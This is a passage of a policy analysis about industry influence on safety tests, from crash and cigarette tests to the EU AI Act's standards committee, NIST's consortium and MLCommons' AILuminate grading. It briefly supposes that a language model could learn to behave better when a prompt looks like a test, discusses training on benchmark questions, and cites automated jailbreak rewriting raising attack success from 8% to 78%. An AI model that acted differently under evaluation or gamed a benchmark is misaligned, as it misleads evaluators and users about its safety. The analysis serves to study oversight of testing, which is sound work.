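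IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that by June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. That proportion excludes unchanged models, so it overstates the improvement across the market. Even so, few of the tests in this section led to such quick improvement in the products.

IIHS then checked whether the improvement also protected passengers. It ran passenger-side crashes on seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. The Toyota RAV4's driver-side rating had risen from poor in 2013 to good by 2015, but its passenger side would have rated poor, with the barrier pushing up to 13 inches further into the car than on the driver's side. Some of the other SUVs looked the same on both sides, and the engineers found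 the difference only by crashing them.

Car makers hadn't broken any rule. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. It added a passenger-side test in 2017. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

### What the cases have in common

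Companies improved whatever the test measured, even when an outsider had written it, but the public gained more from some tests than from others. A car maker had to build a car that protected the driver in a crash to get a better rating, while a cigarette maker could lower its tar figure just by adding holes to the filter. The crash rating tracked harm more closely than the tar figure did, and a company that helps write a test has a reason to prefer one that tracks harm loosely.

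Regulators and companies also used the misleading results for purposes the tests weren't designed for. Regulators adopted the smoking machine to rank cigarettes, and companies used the results to suggest that some were safer. The EU based emissions targets on its old driving cycle, which wasn't designed to measure fuel consumption. A BS 8414 result applies only to the wall tested, but Kingspan used one to sell insulation for almost any wall. The same can happen with an AI benchmark when a company writes it to compare research models and later puts the score in its sales material.

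The problem came to light sooner when outsiders had a cheap way to measure how a product performed in real use. Drivers could record how much fuel they bought, so researchers could track the gap between test results and actual fuel use from year to year. Measuring cigarettes with the filter holes covered required a laboratory, but any government could have paid for one much earlier. Outsiders had no comparable way to measure how cladding performed until a building burned.

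Exposing the tests' flaws wasn't enough to get them fixed. The ISO cigarette method is still in EU law, partly because changing it means changing a rule that companies can defend in court. IIHS isn't bound by such a rule and added its passenger-side test about a year after finding the problem. But this flexibility also makes it harder for car makers to challenge a test they think is unfair than it would be under a standards body's procedures.

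### Why these cases can't show how common the problem is

Company involvement in safety tests leaves more records when it ends in scandal. Historians can study the tobacco industry's memos because American states and smokers sued, and the Grenfell papers became public because 72 people died. When a company's engineers help write a sensible test and nothing goes wrong, nobody holds an inquiry. The American boiler code is one of the few successes that people still write about, mainly because the explosions before it were so terrible.

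If five safety tests misled the public badly, the failure rate would be 2.5% if manufacturers had helped write 200 tests and 50% if they had helped write only ten. Someone reading about scandals would see the same five cases either way, so the cases alone can't show the failure rate. They do show that certain kinds of influence are possible, and that some of them lasted for decades.

The crash tests are also a hand-picked example, included because they went well. IIHS differs from ISO's tobacco committee in more than its independence. Buyers care about surviving a crash, ratings appear under each model's name, and a stronger car can still sell at a profit. A tobacco company couldn't have made cigarettes safe with a comparably small design change. If IIHS had written the cigarette test, the figures on the packs would probably have been more accurate, but the cigarettes might have been nearly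 as harmful.

A better study would list all the safety tests in an industry, including the routine ones, record who wrote each one, and compare its results with injuries or other real outcomes. The fuel-use research comes closest because it covers ordinary cars from many makers. But every car in it was tested under the same rules, so it can show how the gap between test results and real fuel use grew, but not whether different authors would have prevented it.

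### Where AI is different

A car's structure usually stays much the same for years, so its crash rating describes the car people are buying. An AI developer can change a chatbot's model, filters or instructions in any week. Kingspan's 2005 result went out of date after one change to the product, and a chatbot's results could go out of date several times a year, so a safety score means little without the exact version and date. Running 12,000 prompts again is much easier, though, than repeating a crash or fire test, which destroys a car or a wall.

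Optimizing for a test also takes less work in AI than in car making. Toyota had to redesign part of the RAV4 to do better in the small-overlap test, which made drivers safer but did little for passengers. A developer can train a model on a test's questions in far less time, and the model may be no safer in ordinary use. The same can happen by accident through contamination, when test questions end up in the training data, which has no equivalent in crash testing.

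Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised laboratory tests. A language model might learn in training to behave better when a prompt looks like a test, without any engineer intending it. Its users would be no better off than Volkswagen's customers, but an investigator might find no memo showing an intent to cheat. Testers would have to look for the difference in behaviour itself, for example by disguising tests as ordinary use.

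The biggest difficulty is that no instrument measures a chatbot's harm the way a fuel meter measures a car's fuel use. Emmerson and colleagues came close to a road test by giving models simulated jobs, but these were still tests that somebody designed. Developers hold the records of real conversations, which are private and which outsiders normally can't see. A government could require developers to check a sample of those conversations and report the results, much as the EU requires fuel data from car makers. It would then need to decide which answers were harmful, which is harder than measuring fuel because the scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared often disagreed about the same answers.

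## The European committee that writes standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will depend on technical standards that a private committee has spent years writing. In January 2025 the committee's participants included employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei. A flawed test is hard to remove once a law depends on it, as the EU's cigarette limits show.

### From the law to a presumption of conformity

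The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which make up perhaps 10–15% of all AI and include systems for schools, workplaces, courts and critical infrastructure. For example, if software screens job applications, its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must manage its risks, use suitable data and make sure it is accurate. The Act leaves out most of the detail. It requires the remaining risk to people's health, safety and rights to be "acceptable", but gives no figure for how often the software may wrongly reject women.

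The gap is deliberate. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission described how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act. It amended the request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021. JTC 21's experts write a draft and then open it to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. The national bodies vote on the final text. The Commission then assesses whether the standard does what the law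 requires and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only that last step changes anyone's legal position. Once the reference appears, a product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. If the standard for hiring software covered accuracy but left out security, the provider would have to show in some other way that its product was secure.

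Providers don't have to use harmonised standards, but Corporate Europe Observatory expects most of them to, because that is the easiest way to comply. The group also points out that providers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most high-risk systems. A company's engineers could therefore help write a standard that their colleagues then use to assess the company's own product. Celotex, by comparison, had to have its insulation tested by an outside laboratory. Public authorities can still inspect an AI system after it goes on sale, but if it follows a lax standard, they start by presuming that it is legal.

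Some of JTC 21's drafts are about testing, and cover accuracy and robustness, ways to measure bias, and how to choose and interpret tests of systems that process images. Others describe procedures, such as how a company should manage quality. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to specify processes more than outcomes, and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. For example, a company that makes hiring software could take every step a standard requires to find bias in its data and still sell software that discriminates.

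Providers have an obvious reason to prefer standards that require steps over standards that limit errors, since they can always complete the steps but might fail to meet the limit. There are also legitimate reasons to prefer steps, because one error limit would hardly suit both exam marking and border control, and engineers have little experience of writing limits for discrimination. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, researchers whom Corporate Europe Observatory cites, observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show that a product respects fundamental rights. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), they still see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

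### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom other users' posts clearly described as involved. They found a few more through conference biographies and similar pages. By January 2025 they had 143 names.

| Group | People | Share |
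|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

People from corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the committee's members. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one member. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

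In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It also said that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory had missed over a quarter of them.

Two months later, a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness, chaired by a trade union representative, sent the committee's experts a questionnaire. In its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It gave no figures and didn't say how many people had answered.

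The committee can hardly have changed that much in two months, but both counts could have been made in good faith. Much depends on how consultants were classified. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's list called themselves independents, and none of the 29 people in the last row worked in industry, 62% of the list would fall outside industry. Classifying the consultants as industry would reduce that share to 45%, leaving industry with the majority.

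If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members and Corporate Europe Observatory was right about the 143 it classified, corporations and consultancies could have held anywhere from 39% to 68% of the places, depending on who the other 57 members were.

Each method may also have been more likely to find certain kinds of people. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to mention the committee online. But I expect consultants to mention it more often than civil servants do, because doing so helps them find clients.

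 A questionnaire from a task group on inclusiveness, for its part, probably got more answers from people who care about inclusiveness.

### Who drafts and who votes

Neither count shows who does the work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the questionnaire asked about time commitments, but the Commission passed on only the split between interests. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there follow the work and at most five write the standards. If JTC 21 is similar, the employers of a few people matter more than the percentages in either count.

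JTC 21 votes by country. Each country's standards body agrees a position in a national "mirror committee" and sends a delegation. Four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have a right under EU law to take part, but not to vote. The American balance rule limits each interest's share of the voting committee, whereas in Europe the balance of the vote depends heavily on who joins the national committees.

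Industry was heavily represented on the national committees that Corporate Europe Observatory could examine. More than half of the French committee's members came from industry and 4% from civil society. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part despite Brexit, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and the electronics company Philips had more branches on the membership list than civil society had organisations.

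Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. In February 2024 the Irish standards body and Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission said that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue themselves, and that a university hosted the next meeting. The head of a delegation has to present the position its national committee has agreed, which limits the head's power but doesn't eliminate it. One expert on the committee said, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

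Other interests also hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but that money has to cover all their work on standards, not only AI.

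Some of the text was also written elsewhere, which gives its original writers an advantage. More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's list closely resembled standards from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO and IEC documents, and six of the editors worked for companies. The organisations that represent consumers and workers in JTC 21 don't automatically get a place on the international committee.

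### What the Commission can stop

A dispute over one of those international standards, ISO/IEC 42001, is the best evidence of how well the Commission's checks work. The standard describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. The same Microsoft employee edited both the standard and the corresponding item in JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for the EU to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management.

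ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects women. To the organisation, the risk is a lawsuit or a bad reputation, and it might reasonably weigh that against the profit from selling the software. Under the Act, the harm to the women is itself the risk. For this reason, the Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a separate one, EN 18286. The argument delayed the work by more than a year.

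So the Commission did stop a standard that suited large companies better than it met the law's requirements. But the flaw was in a basic definition, where a lawyer could find it. A flaw in a test method, like the one in the utility factor for plug-in hybrids, would be harder to spot.

Seven Commission officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers. They attend meetings, explain the law and warn about problems, but they don't vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Under their checklist, tests must be reproducible and requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices. They will use it again for the final review.

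The Commission used the consultancy EY to assess drafts of earlier standards. EY works for companies in the industry and has people on JTC 21, and the Commission has said that EY won't assess the AI standards. Commission officials will assess them, with help from the Commission's research centre.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it can't interfere with the technical content of one that meets the legal requirements. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Like the floor in the earlier model, these checks work only if officials can recognise a standard that is too lax.

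The Commission defends industry's large role by saying that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the specifications. It also rejected a proposal to apply to the committee the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because AI providers could then no longer take part. This is a good argument against excluding providers but a weak one against publishing the names of members and their employers, which would exclude nobody.

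### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September.

The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it wasn't responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, Anjinho wrote that this seemed hard to reconcile with the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The legal argument relied on *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work on harmonised standards to "detailed monitoring",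 and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

The Commission then accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but it did not accept that the public had a right to follow the drafting. It argued that the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It also argued that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

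The argument about legal effect is reasonable, but under it people gain a right to see the standard only after the committee has finished it. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, because anyone affected can read a draft and comment. However, the enquiry doesn't show which company proposed a clause or what the committee rejected.

The Commission also said that the committee's online platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert, so officials who relied on it couldn't have noticed seven experts from different countries who all worked for the same company. The committee's code of conduct forbids people who use information that isn't in the official minutes from revealing who else takes part, unless they have consent. This is a little narrower than critics have suggested, because Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the rule without those limits. Still, one participant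 from a non-profit thought the confidentiality rules were too broad to allow even a discussion of who was on the committee.

In April 2026, Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court hadn't decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

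The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her reasons, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), were that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

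The Ombudsman's inquiry was about the Commission's conduct. Her finding of no maladministration means that the Commission supervised the process properly. It doesn't show that JTC 21 is balanced or settle the dispute between the two counts. She also can't force the Commission to follow her suggestions.

### Late standards and the fallback

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. In October of that year, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have them ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), one measure was to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. This is a sensible way to save time, but it also means that people whose employers can spare them do more of the writing.

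By December 2025 only one of the standards the Commission had requested, EN 18286, had reached public enquiry. The ETUC's newsletter reported that the experts working on risk management were dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, and that others were rewriting the cybersecurity draft because the Commission had found it wasn't good enough to cite. The committee expected to open the enquiry on accuracy and robustness in February 2026. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman that month, the Official Journal hadn't cited any harmonised standards for the AI Act.

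Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the work because they preferred international standards. Nobody has produced evidence of this, and the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 would have taken time even if everyone had acted in good faith.

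Delay can still benefit companies, whoever causes it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems apply only once standards and other support were available. Under that proposal, a slow committee could have delayed those rules too. But providers would also have had a reason to want the standards soon, since without them they can't be sure what the law requires.

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" to replace missing or deficient harmonised standards. In February 2026 it wasn't planning any, but it said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

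The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested a more ambitious use of common specifications in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. It wanted them to cover concerns about safety and fundamental rights that the standards missed. It also proposed that a benchmarking institute take up questions that JTC 21 avoided or answered badly, because it expected the committee to concentrate on procedures and documents. Even if the Commission never wrote a common specification, a credible threat to do so would give companies less to gain from a slow or lax committee. The threat is credible only if the Commission has enough experts to carry it out, and the Commission blames the delays on a shortage of experts.

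### The code of practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's standards for the Act deal with high-risk uses of AI. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate duties, and a code of practice sets out how they can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. For the makers of chatbots A and B, the code probably matters more than JTC 21's standards.

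The Commission's AI Office appointed independent chairs to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. It received 430 written submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part. But the model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, without the other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in January 2025 that the providers would do most of the work, and that the process was at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21.

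When the first draft came out in November 2024, Bengio and another chair, Nuria Oliver, wrote that providers would have to reduce risks that they are "uniquely placed to address". Their position is a good reason to ask providers how they would reduce those risks, and some of the answers may involve trade secrets. But neither point is a reason to deny outsiders a summary of what each company asked the chairs to change.

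Signatories commit to outside evaluation, which few companies would have volunteered for, so the prediction that providers would write the code for themselves looks too strong in hindsight. The workshops may still have softened other parts of the code. Checking this would require comparing the successive drafts with a record of what the providers asked for in the workshops.

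## American consortia that write AI tests: NIST and MLCommons

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so companies there mostly adopt AI tests and standards by choice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, runs a consortium in which developers help prepare standards for testing AI. MLCommons belongs to that consortium and publishes its own test, AILuminate, which grades named products.

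### Who belongs to NIST's consortium

NIST invited organisations to join its AI Safety Institute Consortium through a notice in the Federal Register (2023). Work began in January 2024, and more than 280 organisations took part. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and said it would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. The government had dropped "safety" from the name of NIST's AI institute a year earlier (MeriTalk, *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, 2026).

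The membership list that NIST published in October 2026 has about 190 names. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement, so some original members may have left or not signed yet. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. It also includes METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate developers' models, along with dozens of universities and a few civil society groups, such as the World Privacy Forum.

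Publishing the list makes the consortium more open than the European committee, whose members Corporate Europe Observatory had to find on LinkedIn. But the list doesn't show which task groups an organisation joined or how many people it sent. NIST must know the number of people, because its *AI Consortium FAQs* require each organisation to name everyone who takes part, even temporarily.

Any organisation, including a foreign one, may apply if it can contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST screens applicants and picks from those with complete applications in the order they applied. Each new member signs a research agreement. Neither the announcement nor the FAQs limit the share of places that developers may hold, whereas ANSI's balance rule does so for committees that write formal standards. Picking members in order of application also suits organisations that pay someone to watch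 for government notices.

The consortium has six task groups:

| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation "zero draft" | Prepare an early draft of a standard on how to test AI |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Build tools for NIST's programme on assessing AI's risks and effects |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identify gaps in the science of testing |
| Bias effects and limitations (BENGAL) | Work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on misinformation, data leaks and faulty reasoning |
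| Documentation cards | Write templates for describing models, datasets and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Share ways of measuring these dangers |

NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products in the consortium, so developers there have no bad scores of their own to suppress, but they can influence the drafts and methods. The consortium's FAQs have no rule on who may see a task group's unfinished work or hold back its conclusions. They do limit members to one approved passage when describing the consortium publicly, and NIST wants to approve opinion articles before publication.

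The approved passage includes a statement that NIST endorses no product, so the rule probably exists to stop companies from advertising their membership as an endorsement. The rule could also silence critics, because a charity that thought developers had weakened a draft on self-harm testing would have to ask NIST before making that complaint in a newspaper.

### The route of the zero draft

A zero draft is a fairly complete early version of a standard, which NIST writes and then hands to a private standards body. NIST began its zero drafts project in March 2025 because people kept asking for AI standards sooner and with a wider range of contributors. One of the project's first two topics is testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

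Developers can influence the draft from the beginning. NIST first asked the public which topics to choose. It then published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), and took comments until 12 September. TechNet (2025), a trade group whose members include many leading AI developers, commented that day. The US Chamber of Commerce also commented that day, praising a process that could lead to voluntary standards "grounded in industry expertise" (Richards, 2025, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*).

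A company can also hold a "listening session" at which people give NIST their views aloud. Written comments become part of the public record, but the outline doesn't provide for a public record of these sessions. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, also lists the consortium among the project's sources of advice. A large developer can therefore comment under its own name, through a trade group, at a session and in the task group, while a small charity may only be able to send one email.

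At this stage, NIST decides what goes into the text. Its control ends when it submits the draft to INCITS/AI, a private-sector committee. INCITS/AI represents the United States in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the draft as a project, and SC 42 decides whether to take it up. After that, NIST expects to have no more say than any other contributor.

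A developer that loses an argument with NIST can raise it again in INCITS/AI, and perhaps a third time through the national body of another country where it has an office. Wording from a NIST zero draft might also eventually reach JTC 21, the European committee, which draws heavily on ISO and IEC documents.

The planned standard would contain fairly little for a developer to weaken. NIST thinks AI testing is changing too fast for detailed technical rules, so the draft will offer a general framework with no pass mark, in which each organisation sets its own objectives. A developer could follow the standard faithfully while choosing an easy objective, and the standard might make the easy test look more respectable.

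The outline's distinction between verification and validation could still help buyers. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. If a school buys a chatbot, the maker can verify that it refuses every request on a list, but validation requires knowing what pupils ask. According to the outline, developers usually understand their models better than anybody else but often don't know how customers use them. Schools and hospitals therefore have as good a claim as developers to a place in the drafting.

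In late July 2026 the testing draft was still an outline, although the project had published its other draft, on documentation, in full. In August, NIST separately published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft four-stage method for designing assessments, and took comments until October. The framework also leaves organisations to build tests around their own goals.

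### An agency that helps and tests the industry

Unlike the consortium, NIST's AI institute tests companies' models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for demonstrable dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It would also help companies develop voluntary standards and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

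These jobs can conflict. CAISI's staff don't profit when a model passes, so they don't have a conflict of interest in the sense of private gain. But a test showing that a popular American model is dangerous could help a foreign government justify the regulation that CAISI is supposed to resist. The British government worried about a similar conflict at its construction regulator.

By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

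Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, and a centre that tests for weapons has legitimate reasons to keep some results secret. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the critics are right, and Congress began asking about it in August. By then, OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

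### Who works on AILuminate

MLCommons has 501(c)(6) status, the American tax category for business leagues and trade associations. According to Ghosh and colleagues, its board balances academics, small companies and large ones. Sponsors helped support its AILuminate test, though the paper doesn't give the amounts. The AI Verify Foundation, a partner in Singapore, also helped develop the test.

Most members of the working group are researchers and engineers. Ghosh and colleagues' author list, a rough guide to which companies took part, includes people from Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and Cohere, as well as many universities and an employee of the European Commission's AI Office. The three chairs were Peter Mattson of Google, Percy Liang of Stanford and Joaquin Vanschoren of the Eindhoven University of Technology.

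Google and Meta had people among the paper's authors and models among the first products tested. OpenAI's link was looser, since the paper lists one of its employees in the acknowledgments, for feedback or other help, but none as an author. Anthropic's models were also in the first results, but nobody from Anthropic is listed as an author or in the acknowledgments. One could test whether membership improves a company's scores by comparing how members and non-members score on AILuminate and on some independent measure. Comparing AILuminate grades alone wouldn't be enough, since a company that sends people to a safety group may also build safer models.

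### Hazards that a disclaimer can fix

AILuminate covers 12 hazards. Five involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Another five are nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, matter only in some settings, so users of the standard may leave them out.

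A developer's interest could influence how the test defines a bad answer. On medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, graders check only whether the chatbot gave advice and whether it included a disclaimer, which may appear anywhere in the answer. They must ignore whether the advice is correct. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose could pass by also telling the user to consult a doctor.

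Adding a disclaimer to medical advice is a much easier way to improve a model's AILuminate score than making the advice accurate. That doesn't show that developers asked for the rule that rewards disclaimers. The rule may exist because human graders without medical training can spot a disclaimer but not a wrong dose, and the paper openly lists inaccurate medical advice among the things AILuminate doesn't test.

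The main protection at this stage is that the group is open and decides by consensus. But Ghosh and colleagues concede that AILuminate had no public comment period, so a charity that can't spare anyone for the meetings has less protection than it would under ANSI's rules. Another limitation is that the hazards and guidelines follow American cultural norms.

### Outside writers, but no expert attackers

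MLCommons drew on more than 25 contacts and applications to find the three outside suppliers that wrote the questions, and invited six organisations to submit full proposals. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals, and a seventh, who had no vote, managed the process. The paper doesn't identify the six scorers or their employers, so outsiders can't check whether any of them worked for a tested company.

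Each supplier wrote about a third of the prompts, spread evenly over the hazards, so a supplier with ties to one developer could affect only part of the test. MLCommons had the suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as one test needed, then split the prompts into a practice test and a hidden one. Suppliers also had to say whether a language model had helped to write a prompt, because that model might have an unfair advantage in answering it.

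Half of the prompts come from a "naive" user who asks outright for something harmful. The rest come from a "knowledgeable" user who tries an excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None come from an expert attacker who studies a chatbot's answers and adjusts the next question, though Ghosh and colleagues say such an attacker would get unsafe answers much more often.

In a pilot study by PRISM Eval, a French company, a program rewrote prompts step by step and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The tricks that worked on one AI system were often less effective on another, so the choice of tricks could change which company does best. All developers might prefer a test without expert attackers, and scoring suppliers' bids does not protect against a shared preference. That preference could also have an innocent explanation, since a fixed list of questions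 is cheaper and easier to repeat than an attack designed for each model.

MLCommons also asked psychiatrists at a Stanford laboratory to review answers about suicide and self-harm, because general annotators may miss signs that a clinician would notice. The psychiatrists devised a method based on how suicidal the user seems to be. MLCommons planned to use it in a later release, so the first version relied on general annotators for these answers, although this is one of the areas where specialists know most.

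### A grader that raises too many alarms

To train its AI graders, MLCommons hired two companies to label answers from several AI systems. Three people judged each sampled answer, and the majority decided. MLCommons chose to have the graders rarely pass unsafe answers, even though this meant they would often fail safe ones. This is a sensible choice for a safety test, and few developers would have made it out of self-interest.

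Ghosh and colleagues argue that the false alarms have much less effect on the grades because they affect the reference models too. That is only partly right, because false alarms add to a model's violation rate and can narrow the gap between good and bad models.

Suppose a chatbot's true violation rate is 3%, three times the reference's 1%, which earns a "Poor". If the grader also wrongly fails 1% of safe answers, the measured rates are about 4% and 2%, so the ratio falls to two and the grade rises to "Fair". The same error lowers the grade of a chatbot with a true rate of 0.4%. Its measured rate is about 1.4%, so its ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and its grade drops from "Very Good" to "Good".

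The makers of weaker models therefore gain from a grader that raises many false alarms. MLCommons has people check a sample of the grader's decisions, and the paper warns that a model's margin of error can span several grades. Both help, but a buyer who sees only the grade "Fair" won't know about either.

### Grades that depend on other companies' models

The reference models must have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and relatively open weights, which people can download. MLCommons takes the two such models that do best on the test and uses the higher of their violation rates as the reference rate. It sets every grade except "Excellent" by dividing the tested model's violation rate by the reference rate.

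Suppose chatbot B gives unsafe answers to 4% of the 12,000 prompts, which is 480 answers, whatever other companies do. Its grade could be any of these:

| Rates of the two best small open models | Reference rate | B's ratio | B's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% and 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.3 | Poor |
| 1.2% and 2% | 2% | 2 | Fair |
| 2.5% and 4% | 4% | 1 | Good |
| 5% and 8% | 8% | 0.5 | Very Good |

The same 480 answers get a "Poor" if small open models are very safe and a "Very Good" if those models are unsafe, even though a user who asks B about self-harm faces the same risk in both cases.

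Hazard grades work in the same way. Chatbot A gave unsafe answers to 10% of self-harm prompts in the earlier example. If the worse of the two reference models also failed 10% of them, A would get a "Good" for self-harm. A hazard that small open models handle badly therefore has a lenient pass mark, even if it is one of the most serious.

Developers can affect the reference rate because they make the reference models. Google and Meta both publish small open models. A company can't loosen the standard by releasing an unsafe one, since only the two best count, but it has a slight reason not to release a very safe one. In the third row of the table, a new open model with a rate of 1% would lower the reference rate from 4% to 2.5%. B's ratio would rise to 1.6 and its grade would fall to "Fair". If the same company made both models, releasing the new one would lower B's grade.

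This incentive is probably too weak to change anyone's release plans. Someone who wanted easier grades would have a better opportunity in a debate over the rule itself. They could propose reducing the size limit from 15 billion parameters to five billion, which would rule out some of the best candidates but could sound like a way to include poorer users with less powerful computers. The current rule limits this kind of influence because MLCommons published it in advance and it leaves nobody free to pick a convenient reference model. Changing it would take a group decision.

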